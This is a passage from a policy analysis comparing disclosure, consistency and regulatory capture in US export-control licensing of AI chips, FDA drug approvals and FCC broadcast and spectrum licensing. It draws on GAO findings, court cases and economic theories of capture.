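The law does not require BIS to tell even the two committees its reasons, any licence conditions or the date of each decision. Without the date, members cannot calculate how long an application took, even though delay is among exporters' main complaints. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Export Control Transparency Act Signed Into Law*, concluded that Congress had gained little new authority but might get the information faster and more regularly. Regular reporting is still useful, because legislators need to know what to ask for before they can request documents.

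The new reports may also discourage some applications. Luciano Racco, an export lawyer, told Export Compliance Daily that companies should weigh possible congressional inquiries and the damage from a leak before applying to sell to a listed buyer. If some companies decide not to apply, the approval rate could rise without any change in BIS's standards.

The largest disclosure so far came outside these annual reports, on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of applications by Nvidia and its rival AMD. The two companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The announcement cites Mast's own authority under the 2018 Act and does not mention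 a vote, although the Act leaves it to the full committee to decide whether to release confidential submissions.

According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, BIS approved 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The BIS records marked the licences as approved but not shipped, and Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping these chips to China. The published figures do not show how many of the other 2.6 million chips BIS had refused and how many it was still reviewing.

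The four Chinese companies that the committee highlighted are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). The 2025 law does not use that list, so BIS can approve a very large sale to a company on it without having to include the sale in the new annual report.

BIS's count of 16 new Entity List licences during most of 2025 has a similar gap. Earlier disclosures were selective too. Export Compliance Daily reported that when BIS published a summary of its China licensing in 2024, it gave the House committee more data privately and announced, without naming the holders, that it had revoked eight Huawei-related licences. The public mostly sees figures that an official or a legislator had a reason to release.

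### Quarterly statistics in Britain

The British government also licenses sensitive exports case by case, and it publishes far more about the results. *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (UK government, 2026) states that the government issues quarterly statistics on the licences it has granted, refused and revoked, and on the applications it has rejected. Anyone can build a table from the same data in an online database, but the figures do not name the exporters.

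Britain has also published extra figures on Israel since May 2024, because of public concern about the war in Gaza. These include the number of applications still in progress on a given date. If BIS published similar figures for China, outsiders could see whether its backlog is growing.

A change of computer systems left some British statistics incomplete between early 2023 and early 2025, and the government attached warnings to the affected figures. In 2025 the government still took about four and a half months after the end of a quarter to publish. The comparison with BIS is imperfect, because the British figures cover weapons as well as civilian technology, while the US State Department licenses most American arms exports. Still, British officials handled almost 15,000 applications for standard single-exporter licences in 2025, about half of BIS's total caseload, and regularly published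 figures on their refusals.

### Refusal letters at the FDA

The FDA has long published much more about the drugs it approves than about those it turns down. Since 2007, the law has required it to post its review file for an entirely new drug within 30 days of approval. The file contains the staff's scientific reviews and a summary of any serious disagreements, including those among the reviewers. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of AI companies, considers this one of the agency's main achievements. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), it argues that companies had to produce evidence about how their drugs worked before they could sell them, and the FDA then turned the companies' internal documents into information for the public.

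If the FDA refused a drug, however, it normally kept the complete response letter confidential. Its regulations generally prevent it from releasing data from an application before approval, or even from confirming that an application exists unless the company has already made that public. The reasoning is that a rival could learn from the letter which trial design had failed, how the company makes the drug and how far behind schedule it is. Once the drug is on sale, much of this information loses its value to competitors. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Medicines Agency must publish its reasons for refusing a drug (*The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, Clinical Research News, 2015).

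American patients and investors therefore had to rely on what the company chose to announce. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), a study led by Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner of the FDA, examined how reliable those announcements were. It covered all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Lurie and colleagues divided each letter into separate statements about problems with the application and checked whether the company's press release contained a matching statement.

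The letters contained 687 such statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them (14%), according to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*. The shares were similar for statements about effectiveness (16%) and safety (15%). Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

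The 14% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they were. A press release would not normally list every question about manufacturing or labelling, and the study counted minor and serious problems alike. But the companies also left out some of the most serious findings. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 of the letters, and 13 of those companies did not say so in a press release. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of those companies mentioned it.

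Those omissions can affect patients even before the drug is on sale, because people may volunteer for another trial of it without knowing about the deaths. The risk is more direct when a company asks to market an existing drug for a new use, because doctors can already prescribe the drug for that use. Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy professor quoted by The Rheumatologist, said refusal letters would be particularly helpful in such cases.

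Lurie thought that publishing the letters would probably require a change in the FDA's regulations. Ten years later, the agency instead began publishing them by announcement. In July 2025 it released just over 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024, after blacking out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many of these letters were already available in the FDA's approval files, because the agency had since approved all the drugs concerned.

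A second release, in September 2025, contained 89 letters, sent since 2024, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The FDA also said that it would publish future letters soon after sending them. Under that policy, the public no longer has to rely solely on a company's press release to learn about a refusal. But a later commissioner could withdraw a policy made by announcement more easily than one written into regulations.

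### The public record at the FCC

The FCC conducts most of its licensing in public from the start. Anyone can look up an application online and see who owns the applicant and what it wants to build or buy. For a large merger, the FCC usually opens a docket, a numbered public file that holds the companies' submissions, objections from rivals and comments from the public. If the FCC rejects a formal objection to an application, it must explain why in writing. When nobody opposes a routine application, the FCC usually announces its decision in a line of a public notice, without giving reasons.

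Companies can keep sensitive figures out of the public docket by filing a version with the figures blacked out and giving the FCC a complete copy. In major cases, a protective order lets the opposing side's outside lawyers read the complete copy, as long as they do not show it to their clients. The lawyers can then challenge the evidence without their clients learning a competitor's prices.

The FCC's rules on private contacts are meant to stop companies from bypassing the public docket and settling matters privately with a commissioner, a danger Reiss had warned of. In a contested licence case, nobody may discuss the merits with commissioners or their staff unless the other parties receive a copy of any written message or have a chance to attend any meeting. The rules are looser when the FCC is writing regulations, and its staff often apply the looser version to big mergers. Under the looser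 rules, a company may meet a commissioner in private, but it must file a note, normally within two business days, that names everyone present and summarises the discussion. Most lobbying must stop about a week before the commissioners vote at a public meeting.

These rules have gaps. If nobody has opposed an application, the applicant can talk to staff freely because there is no other party to inform. Companies write their own notes of meetings and can keep them vague. In a merger under the looser rules, a call from a member of Congress or another government department goes on the record only if it is substantial and clearly intended to influence the outcome.

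The GAO found in 2007 that FCC staff had told some companies and groups, before the public knew, which proposed rules were coming up for a vote. These groups could lobby just before the ban on contacts began, while others missed the chance. The GAO was examining rule-making, but the same commissioners and staff decide licences.

The table compares what an outsider can usually find out in the three systems.

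| | Export control | Drug approval | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Secret | Public after approval; earlier if the company announces it | Public on filing |
| Reasons | Sent to a refused applicant, with intelligence left out | Full reviews of new drugs after approval | Written decision in contested cases |
| Conditions | Secret | Public | Public |
| Refusals | Yearly totals | Redacted letters since 2025 | Public |

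### How much secrecy is justified?

The case for secrecy is strongest in export control. An application may describe a manufacturing process, a price or a customer's unannounced plans. A refusal may depend on an intercepted message or an informant, and a published explanation could expose the source. If a front company learns from a published refusal that BIS has linked it to a weapons programme, its owners can close it and apply again under another name.

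These arguments do not justify withholding totals for each type of product and destination. Britain publishes comparable figures, and Congress chose not to make the totals in the 2025 reports secret. But when very few companies sell a product, a total can reveal one company's figure to another. If BIS had published only the total number of chips in the applications that Mast later released, Nvidia and AMD could each have subtracted its own figure and learned the other's. BIS could avoid this by merging small categories or delaying publication.

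Names need more protection, at least for a while. A foreign competitor that learns of a pending application could approach the customer and offer to deliver sooner. That danger mostly disappears once the goods have shipped. BIS could therefore publish names a year or two after its decision and still withhold those connected with an investigation. But some customers would object even to delayed publication and might prefer a foreign supplier that could keep their purchases private.

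The argument that publishing licence conditions would warn adversaries is weak for most conditions, because a buyer has to know the limits on how it may use the goods to obey them. If BIS published those conditions, outsiders could judge disputes like the one between BIS and the Defense Department over dropped terms. Conditions that describe secret monitoring would still have to stay private.

For drugs, the trade-secret argument is much stronger for a manufacturing method than for deaths in a trial. The FDA's redacted letters show that officials can separate the two. Publication may still hurt the company, because a rival can avoid the company's mistakes without paying for a failed trial. If companies expected to lose much this way, they might take on fewer risky projects. But publication would also spare patients from trials that repeat a known failure.

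Governments have less reason to hide the standards they apply than the facts of a particular case, though the US framework for clearing frontier AI models remains unpublished. Publishing an exact limit does make it easier for companies to design around it. After BIS set performance thresholds for chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed new chips for China that fell just below them, and BIS had to tighten the rule a year later. A secret threshold would have made this harder, but companies trying to comply would not have known what they could sell.

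BIS has the best grounds for secrecy when its reasons come from intelligence. But many refusals probably rest on ordinary facts, such as a chip's performance or the buyer's place on a published list. BIS already tells the applicant the legal basis for an intended denial. It could publish that basis with the type of product and the destination, without the names or the intelligence. A refused exporter could then check whether BIS had approved similar sales by other companies.

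## Are similar applications treated alike?

Outsiders can compare how the FCC treated similar applications for broadcast channels, because it published long opinions after its comparative hearings explaining why it preferred one applicant to another. They cannot yet make this comparison for export licences.

### Seven factors without fixed weights

The public-interest standard was so vague that the FCC developed its own criteria for comparative hearings case by case. In 1965 it set them out in a Policy Statement on Comparative Broadcast Hearings. Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* reprints the statement and notes that critics had justly attacked the earlier decisions as inconsistent and arbitrary.

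The statement named two goals: the best practicable service to the public, and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media. It then listed the factors that the FCC would compare:

- diversification, meaning how few other stations and newspapers the applicant owned
- integration, meaning how far the owners would work full-time at the station, with extra credit for local residents and, to a lesser degree, experienced broadcasters
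- proposed programmes, if the applicants' plans differed substantially
- past broadcast record, if it was unusually good or bad
- efficient use of the frequency
- character
- any other relevant and substantial factor.

The FCC called diversification a factor of "primary significance" and gave integration and past record "substantial importance". It said it could not assign the factors absolute values and that the commissioners' views might change as members came and went. Two commissioners dissented because they thought even this statement left the FCC too little flexibility.

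### Boston's Channel 5

The longest of these contests began in 1954, when the FCC decided to license another commercial television station in Boston. *The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings* (Silberberg, 1969) follows it through 15 years of hearings and appeals. Four applicants remained by the first decision in 1957. WHDH already ran two Boston radio stations and belonged to the Herald-Traveler, a local newspaper company. DuMont was a national corporation with television stations in other cities. Massachusetts Bay and Greater Boston were new companies whose backers had smaller broadcasting interests.

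The table gives the FCC's main findings in 1957.

| Factor | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Local residence | WHDH, Massachusetts Bay and Greater Boston (equal) | DuMont |
| Civic participation | Massachusetts Bay, Greater Boston | DuMont |
| Broadcasting experience | DuMont, just ahead of WHDH | Massachusetts Bay, Greater Boston |
| Integration | Massachusetts Bay, WHDH | DuMont |
| Past broadcast record | WHDH | Massachusetts Bay, Greater Boston |
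| Advance planning | WHDH | Greater Boston, DuMont |
| Diversification | Massachusetts Bay, Greater Boston | WHDH |

The official who heard the evidence recommended Greater Boston. The commissioners chose WHDH for its local record and experience, though they conceded that either of the two new companies would have been better for diversifying media ownership. Two commissioners dissented because they gave diversification more weight. WHDH's existing media businesses counted in its favour as experience and against it as concentrated ownership, and the FCC had no legal rule for deciding which mattered more.

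A federal appeals court found the choice permissible in 1958, but it sent the case back after learning that two applicants had met privately with the FCC's chairman. In 1962 the FCC adopted its earlier findings and chose WHDH again. It discounted the harm to diversification because Boston had so many other newspapers and stations. Newton Minow, by then the chairman, dissented and pointed out that the Herald-Traveler now had only three competing newspaper publishers in the city. The majority gave WHDH a licence for four months instead of the usual three years, which invited other companies to challenge it.

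In January 1969 the FCC took the channel away from WHDH and awarded it to a later challenger, Boston Broadcasters. WHDH lost partly because of its newspaper connection, which the FCC had twice excused. By then the case record exceeded 40,000 pages.

Some of this change had a reasonable basis. One Boston daily had closed, and the WHDH president who had met the chairman had died, so the company had lost a local figure whose civic work had counted in its favour. But the FCC also relied on the criteria in its 1965 statement. Kahn points out that, according to a footnote in that statement, it did not deal with challenges to an existing licensee. When broadcasters protested, the FCC replied that WHDH was not a typical licensee seeking renewal, which was true given its four-month licence and the private meetings.

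Other incumbents survived similar challenges. According to the *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, the FCC renewed the licence of the Baltimore radio station WBAL in 1951 because of its good past record, even though the challenger was ahead on integration, local residence and diversification. KHJ-TV in Los Angeles kept its licence in the 1970s although the FCC found its service had not been superior. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that decision in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

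Cowles Broadcasting's Florida station had moved its main studio illegally, and related companies had been involved in mail fraud. The station was also behind its challenger on integration, and Cowles had other media interests. The FCC nevertheless renewed the licence because of the station's "superior" past service, and the court accepted this in 1982 in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. The FCC could give a respectable reason for each decision, but a lawyer who knew the seven factors and the facts of all four cases could not have predicted which incumbent would lose.

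### Friendly's criticism

Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, criticised the FCC's decisions in lectures at Harvard in 1962. Keeffe, Rezneck and Miller (1963), reviewing his book *The Federal Administrative Agencies*, quote his main complaint that the FCC would drift from one rule to another without giving reasons or overruling its old decisions. Friendly said this left its opinion writers "free to pull them out of the drawer" whenever the old rule supported the result they wanted.

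Friendly's complaint still allows an agency to change its mind. If the FCC had announced in 1960 that newspaper owners would normally lose, they could have stopped applying or sold their papers. Because it kept both lines of precedent, it could justify either answer, and an applicant could not show that the FCC had broken a rule. Friendly thought agencies could do better and praised the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, for developing specific standards. But Randolph (1999) recalls in *Administrative Law and the Legacy of Henry J. Friendly* that Friendly suspected rational standards for choosing among broadcasters might be impossible, and suggested auctions instead.

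### The formula that failed in court

The FCC did later try to make its comparisons more exact. By the 1980s it was giving integration a numerical score for each owner who promised to work at the station:

score = 10,000 × (share of ownership) × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

The FCC added up the scores of an applicant's owners, so a company whose owners would all work full-time received 10,000. A lead of 1,250 points was a "clear" advantage, which local residence and experience could not overcome. Suppose one applicant is a veteran broadcaster who has always lived in the town and promises to work 36 hours a week, while the other knows nothing about broadcasting or the town but promises 40. The veteran loses by 8,100 to 10,000 on this criterion, which often decided the case.

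Susan Bechtel lost a contest for an FM radio station in Selbyville, Delaware, partly because she did not propose to run it herself. She said her station would reach 21% more people than the winner's. The FCC at first refused to consider her challenge to its integration policy, which favored owners who would run their own stations. The D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to consider it in 1992 and struck down the policy in *Susan M. Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993).

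The FCC argued that owners who worked at their station had more at stake, took more interest in it and learned more about local needs. The court did not find this very plausible, but the lack of evidence was a larger problem. After 28 years, the FCC had no data showing that integrated stations served the public better. A winner could also sell the station after a year to someone who would never work there. Bechtel challenged the FCC to name one winner who had run a station as promised for any length of time, and the FCC named none.

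The FCC also claimed that integration was at least an objective test. The D.C. Circuit rejected this too, because the arithmetic depended on judgments that the agency made inconsistently. In 1982 an FCC review board counted a Community Affairs Director as a manager, which earned the applicant points. In 1988 it refused to count a Director of Public and Community Affairs, reasoning that the person would not set station policy, and did not mention the earlier case. Friendly had described this habit 26 years earlier.

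Even when the facts were clear, the formula's results could fail to reflect who controlled each company. If two full-time owner-managers held 55% and 45% of their respective companies, neither had a clear advantage, although only the first was sure of control. If they held 88% and 75%, the first had a decisive advantage, although both had control.

The judges acknowledged that the FCC had a difficult job. Relying on intuition would create opportunities for corruption, but if the FCC published the traits of a good broadcaster, applicants would imitate them, and the traits would no longer identify good broadcasters. After the ruling, the FCC suspended its comparative hearings while it looked for new criteria, and Congress later replaced most of the hearings with auctions.

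### Different reviewers at the FDA

Drug reviewers have more evidence to work with, but they do not all handle it the same way. The FDA assigns applications to review divisions by disease. DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok (2014) compared the divisions in *An FDA Report Card*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The fastest, which handled cancer and antiviral drugs, approved new drugs about three times as fast as the neurology division. The report concluded that resources, the complexity of the work and safety did not explain the gap.

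Neurology reviewers may have been slower than cancer reviewers because their applications were harder to judge. A cancer trial can measure within months whether a tumour shrinks, while a trial for Alzheimer's disease depends on memory scores that change slowly and fluctuate from day to day. The difference in speed therefore cannot fully establish that the two divisions treat similar applications differently. To test that, researchers would need to see how another division handled the same applications.

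The amount of evidence behind each approval also varies. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents, 2005–2012* (Downing, Aminawung, Shah and colleagues, 2014) examined the main trials behind 188 new drugs. The FDA had approved 37% of the uses on a single main trial. For 45%, the trials relied entirely on an indirect measure, such as a laboratory result, instead of showing that patients lived longer or felt better. Some of this variation makes sense, because a second large trial may be impossible for a rare disease and unethical for a deadly one.

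A better test of consistency is to give the same application to two separate groups of reviewers, which happens whenever a company applies to market a drug in both the United States and Europe. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020) covers 107 such applications. The FDA and EMA agreed on whether to approve the drug more than 90% of the time, and their disagreements were mostly about whether the drug worked. This is good evidence that approval depends mainly on the drug, although two agencies that each approved 90% of applications at random would still agree 82% of the time.

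The timing of drug approvals also shows signs of arbitrary variation. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more reports of serious side effects. These dates have no bearing on whether a drug is safe, so the most likely explanation is that reviewers hurry to finish pending applications.

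### Two reversals

In July 2025 the FDA asked the drug company Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. Ten days later the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could still walk, explaining that it had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and found that the treatment had not caused it. It kept the pause for patients who could not walk. The FDA gave a new finding as its reason for the change, and it treated the two groups differently because their known risks differed.

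The FDA's reversal on Moderna's flu vaccine in February 2026 is harder to justify. The agency refused to begin reviewing the application because Moderna had compared its vaccine with a standard-dose one rather than the best available care. American health authorities recommend stronger vaccines for people aged 65 and over. Moderna then published earlier correspondence in which the FDA had said a standard-dose comparison would be acceptable, though it had recommended a stronger comparison vaccine for the older participants.

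The FDA agreed to review the application about two weeks after refusing it. Moderna had split its request, seeking full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval, with a further trial, for older people. The health department said discussions with the company had led to a revised approach. The split addressed the scientific objection, which was strongest for older people. But Moderna had not run another trial, and the FDA could have proposed the same arrangement before refusing the application. A smaller company with less money and publicity might not have received a second answer so quickly.

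### Unreliable precedents in export control

BIS officials and the departments that advise them can consult past licences, even though the public cannot. This should help them treat similar sales alike, but only if the records are complete and all of them can see the records. The GAO found problems with both completeness and access in its June 2025 report.

The Defense Department complained that seven licences were missing conditions the departments had settled in the Operating Committee. Its officials discovered the removals while looking up old cases to help them judge new applications. An official who relied on the final licence alone could have concluded that the departments had once thought such a sale safe without those conditions.

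BIS said the conditions it removed were redundant. That may well be right, and removing a redundant condition should change little. BIS also said the conditions violated a 2014 memorandum on standard terms. But Defense officials said both departments' leaders agreed that the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove conditions on its own. The officials also called the memorandum outdated and confusing. BIS said that since 2023 it had agreed to send such disputes to the departments for discussion. The GAO doubted this would be enough, because in the seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after such discussion.

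Reviewers also had unequal access to information. BIS writes reports on the risks posed by particular foreign buyers, but it kept them on a classified website that only a few Defense and Energy staff could open. Energy officials said they did not always know a report existed. Two reviewers could assess the same buyer differently because only one had read the file. Some officials recommended denying an application only to start the dispute process, in which all the departments receive more information. A recommended denial may mean that the reviewer wanted to see the file, so the departments' voting records are a poor guide to how they judge risk.

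The GAO did not measure how often these problems changed a decision, and seven licences are a tiny share of BIS's work. The Commerce Department accepted all four of the GAO's recommendations, including consulting the other departments before changing licence conditions. In December 2025 it told the GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and all four recommendations remain open.

### Telling justified variation from arbitrary variation

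A difference between two decisions is justified if the cases carry different risks, new evidence arrived between the decisions, or the agency had openly changed its policy, as BIS has done several times for Nvidia's chips. The difference is arbitrary if it depends on who reviewed the case, the week it was decided, or which of two conflicting precedents the official chose to cite.

Assigning cases to reviewers at random is the clearest way to tell whether differences in approval rates come from the applications or the reviewers. Each reviewer then receives a similar mix of cases, so large differences must come from the reviewers. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used this method to study American asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. None of the three licensing agencies has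 published a comparable study of its own reviewers.

Assigning applications to reviewers at random would be hard where reviewers are specialists, since a heart specialist should not judge a cancer drug. An agency could instead give a small sample of applications to a second qualified reviewer who did not know the first reviewer's answer, and publish how often the two agreed without naming any company. For export licences, this would be a better measure of consistency than the overall approval rate, and it would take far less work than reviewing everything twice. The agency would also need a dated record of what each reviewer had seen, because two reviewers might disagree only because one of them lacked an intelligence report.

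Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. If every FCC official had applied the integration formula perfectly, identical applicants would have received identical scores for a quality that nobody had shown to matter. An agency can discover such errors only by checking how its decisions turned out. BIS has some of the data it would need. The GAO reports that BIS carried out 1,509 checks on foreign buyers in 2023, some before it decided on a licence and some after the goods had shipped. BIS could compare the later checks with the reviewers' original recommendations to see whether goods were diverted more often when a department had objected to the sale.

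## Do the regulated firms influence the decisions?

Similar applications may end differently because of chance, error or the applicant's influence over officials. Companies that need licences have a reason to seek influence, but officials also have to talk to companies to understand their products, so contact alone is weak evidence of it. Researchers have offered several explanations of why officials might favour some firms, and these explanations predict different patterns of decisions.

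### Why an agency might favour some firms

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He estimated that limits on oil imports cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Each person's share was too small for most people to study the policy or vote on it, but the oil companies had enough at stake to justify a great deal of lobbying.

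Stigler expected politically strong industries to ask for protection from new competitors more often than for cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen steadily, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year. If Stigler is right, we would expect licensing agencies to be hard on newcomers and established firms to defend licensing.

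A law can also favour large firms that did not ask for it. Sam Peltzman, who had tried to measure the cost of the 1962 drug law, later offered a milder version of Stigler's theory. He accepts that a regulation may improve health on balance and still reduce competition, because a large drug company can pay for proof of safety and effectiveness more easily than a small one (Conversable Economist, 2022).

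Stigler said little about how an agency could favour an industry without Congress noticing. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; final version 1991) proposes an explanation based on hidden information. In its model, a regulated company knows whether its costs are high or low. The agency sometimes finds out too, but it can tell Congress that it learned nothing, and Congress cannot check. A low-cost company earns more if Congress doesn't know its costs, so it has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet.

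Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the company. The company must spend $1.25 to give officials $1 of benefit, because bribes are risky and an expensive dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host. It can then offer officials benefits worth up to $8 million. To get an honest report, Congress must reward the agency with at least $8 million, or change the regulation so that the company gains less from the agency's silence.

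Laffont and Tirole wrote that an industry can reward officials by paying bribes, offering them later jobs, building friendships, not criticising the agency in public, or giving campaign money to politicians with power over the agency. Their theory predicts that firms will have the most influence where overseers know the least. By that reasoning, BIS should be more vulnerable than the FDA or the FCC, because the law keeps most of its licensing decisions from the public.

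### How a neutral agency could favour familiar firms

Carpenter (2004) argues in *Protection without Capture* that large, established companies would get faster approvals even if no company had any political influence.

In Carpenter's model, the agency watches a drug's trials to learn how dangerous it is. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise that averages zero, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Approval is hard to reverse, and a harmful drug would damage the agency's reputation for protecting patients. The agency therefore keeps reviewing until the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected harm to its reputation and the value of learning more.

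The agency learns less from further review of a company it already knows well. In a simple example, the agency scores its certainty about a drug, adds one point for each month of review, and acts when the score reaches 10. It might start at 5 for a company that has submitted thirty drugs and finish in five months, but start at 1 for a newcomer with an equally good drug and need nine months. In Carpenter's full model, a familiar company can keep this advantage even if its safety record is worse than average, because the agency is less uncertain about what to expect from it.

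Carpenter found a second advantage for companies that introduce the first drug for a disease. Patients without a treatment may organise and press for approval, as people with AIDS did. Once they have one drug, the pressure falls, so a later drug, even a better one, may take longer to win approval. Large companies often enter such markets first, and they can also survive a delay that would bankrupt a small company with one product.

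These predictions match what researchers had found at the FDA. According to Carpenter, a study by Mary Olson of drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 found shorter reviews for companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications. The GAO also found in 1995 that companies with more submissions got faster reviews. These results fit Stigler's view that big companies control the agency and Carpenter's model of a neutral agency equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare companies with equal experience but different political connections. If the better-connected companies still did better, familiarity could not explain the difference.

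### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that people often diagnose capture from a good story. One famous piece of evidence is an 1892 letter from the railway lawyer Richard Olney to a railway president. Olney advised him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, because it would grow more sympathetic to them as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected the commission to do, not what it did.

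They require a claim of capture to meet three conditions:

- It must define the public interest in a way that others could challenge or disprove.
- It must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- It must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

The shift must also be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision is not enough. Carpenter and Moss admit their standard may miss some real capture, because intent is hard to prove, but they think mistaken accusations are more common.

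They also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of the regulation, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. A few favours to drug companies would therefore not show that Americans would be safer without drug approval.

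### A bought vote in Miami

Bribery is the least common form of influence and the easiest to recognise. In February 1957 the FCC awarded Miami's television Channel 10 to a subsidiary of National Airlines. The official who heard the evidence had recommended the owner of a local radio station instead. A year later, a House subcommittee revealed that Commissioner Richard Mack, who had voted for the subsidiary, had accepted loans and a share in an insurance agency from Thurman Whiteside. Whiteside was a Miami lawyer and an old friend of Mack's, and had been lobbying for the airline.

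Mack resigned in March 1958. Prosecutors charged him and Whiteside, but the first jury could not agree on a verdict. A second jury acquitted Whiteside, and Mack was too ill to stand trial again.

The FCC reopened the contest and found that three of the four applicants had tried to influence commissioners outside the hearing. In 1960, after years of comparing the applicants' merits, it disqualified all three, including the radio owner whom the hearing official had preferred, and awarded the channel to the remaining company.

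Mack's conduct was corrupt, but one vote does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The payments helped one applicant beat three others, so they did not obviously serve the industry as a whole. The other applicants' behaviour is more worrying, because it suggests that private lobbying was ordinary practice. Two applicants for Boston's Channel 5 had also met privately with the FCC's chairman. In 1960 another chairman, John Doerfer, resigned after accepting hospitality from a company that owned several stations.

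The FCC's standard for comparing applicants was so vague that nobody could tell from a written decision that a commissioner had taken money. Congress learned of the payments to Mack only because its investigators could demand documents and question witnesses.

The FCC's treatment of cable television provides better evidence of favour to an industry, though the evidence comes from general rules rather than individual licences. In 1966 the FCC restricted cable companies in the 100 largest markets from bringing in programmes from distant stations. It later limited the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show. The FCC said these rules protected free local television, but they also protected broadcasters from a new competitor, as Stigler's theory would predict.

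A federal appeals court struck down the pay-cable limits in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) because the FCC had not shown that they addressed a real problem. The court had ordered the agency to list its private contacts about the rules. Broadcasters had met FCC staff about 18 times and cable companies about nine times, while the public-interest groups in the case had not met them. The case comes close to meeting the three conditions, since viewers lost choices, broadcasters gained and broadcasters had lobbied hard. But it does not prove that the lobbying caused the rules, because the commissioners may sincerely have feared that local stations would close.

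### Who pays for drug review?

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on new drugs, and critics often cite this as evidence of capture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), company fees covered 7% of the cost of the drug review programme in fiscal 1993 and 75% in 2023. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows that the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from general government funds on the programme, or about 77% from industry.

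The fees do not reward the FDA for approving a particular drug. A company pays its application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides. The law sets the total to be raised from fees, and the FDA then works out what each company must pay. About 80% of the total is meant to come from yearly charges on drugs already approved, so an extra approval mainly lowers the charge on other drugs rather than bringing the agency more income. The law also waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, which makes it easier for new firms to enter the market.

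The industry gets its influence when the FDA's power to collect fees comes up for renewal, which happens every five years. BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies, notes that the agency will lose that power after 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. Patient groups and academics can comment, but the Congressional Research Service says that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, and argues that this weakens the agency.

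The companies therefore strongly influence how the FDA organises its work. It is much harder to establish whether their money makes reviewers more lenient. The FDA depended heavily on fees between 2000 and 2012, yet it initially turned down half of the new drugs submitted in those years. That is difficult to reconcile with complete industry control, but it does not rule out a gradual decline in standards, because companies may have responded to easier approvals by submitting weaker drugs.

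### Later jobs and advisers' payments

A reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company may hesitate to offend one. In *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (2016), Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad searched for the later jobs of 55 medical reviewers who had worked on cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Twenty-six had left the FDA, and 15 of those had gone on to work or consult for drug companies.

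These figures show that reviewers may have a motive to be lenient, but Bien and Prasad did not study whether the 15 had been more lenient than their colleagues. Drug companies employ many of the people who understand cancer trials, so specialists who leave the FDA will often join them. A future employer might also prefer a reviewer with a reputation for strictness, who could find the weaknesses in an application before the FDA did.

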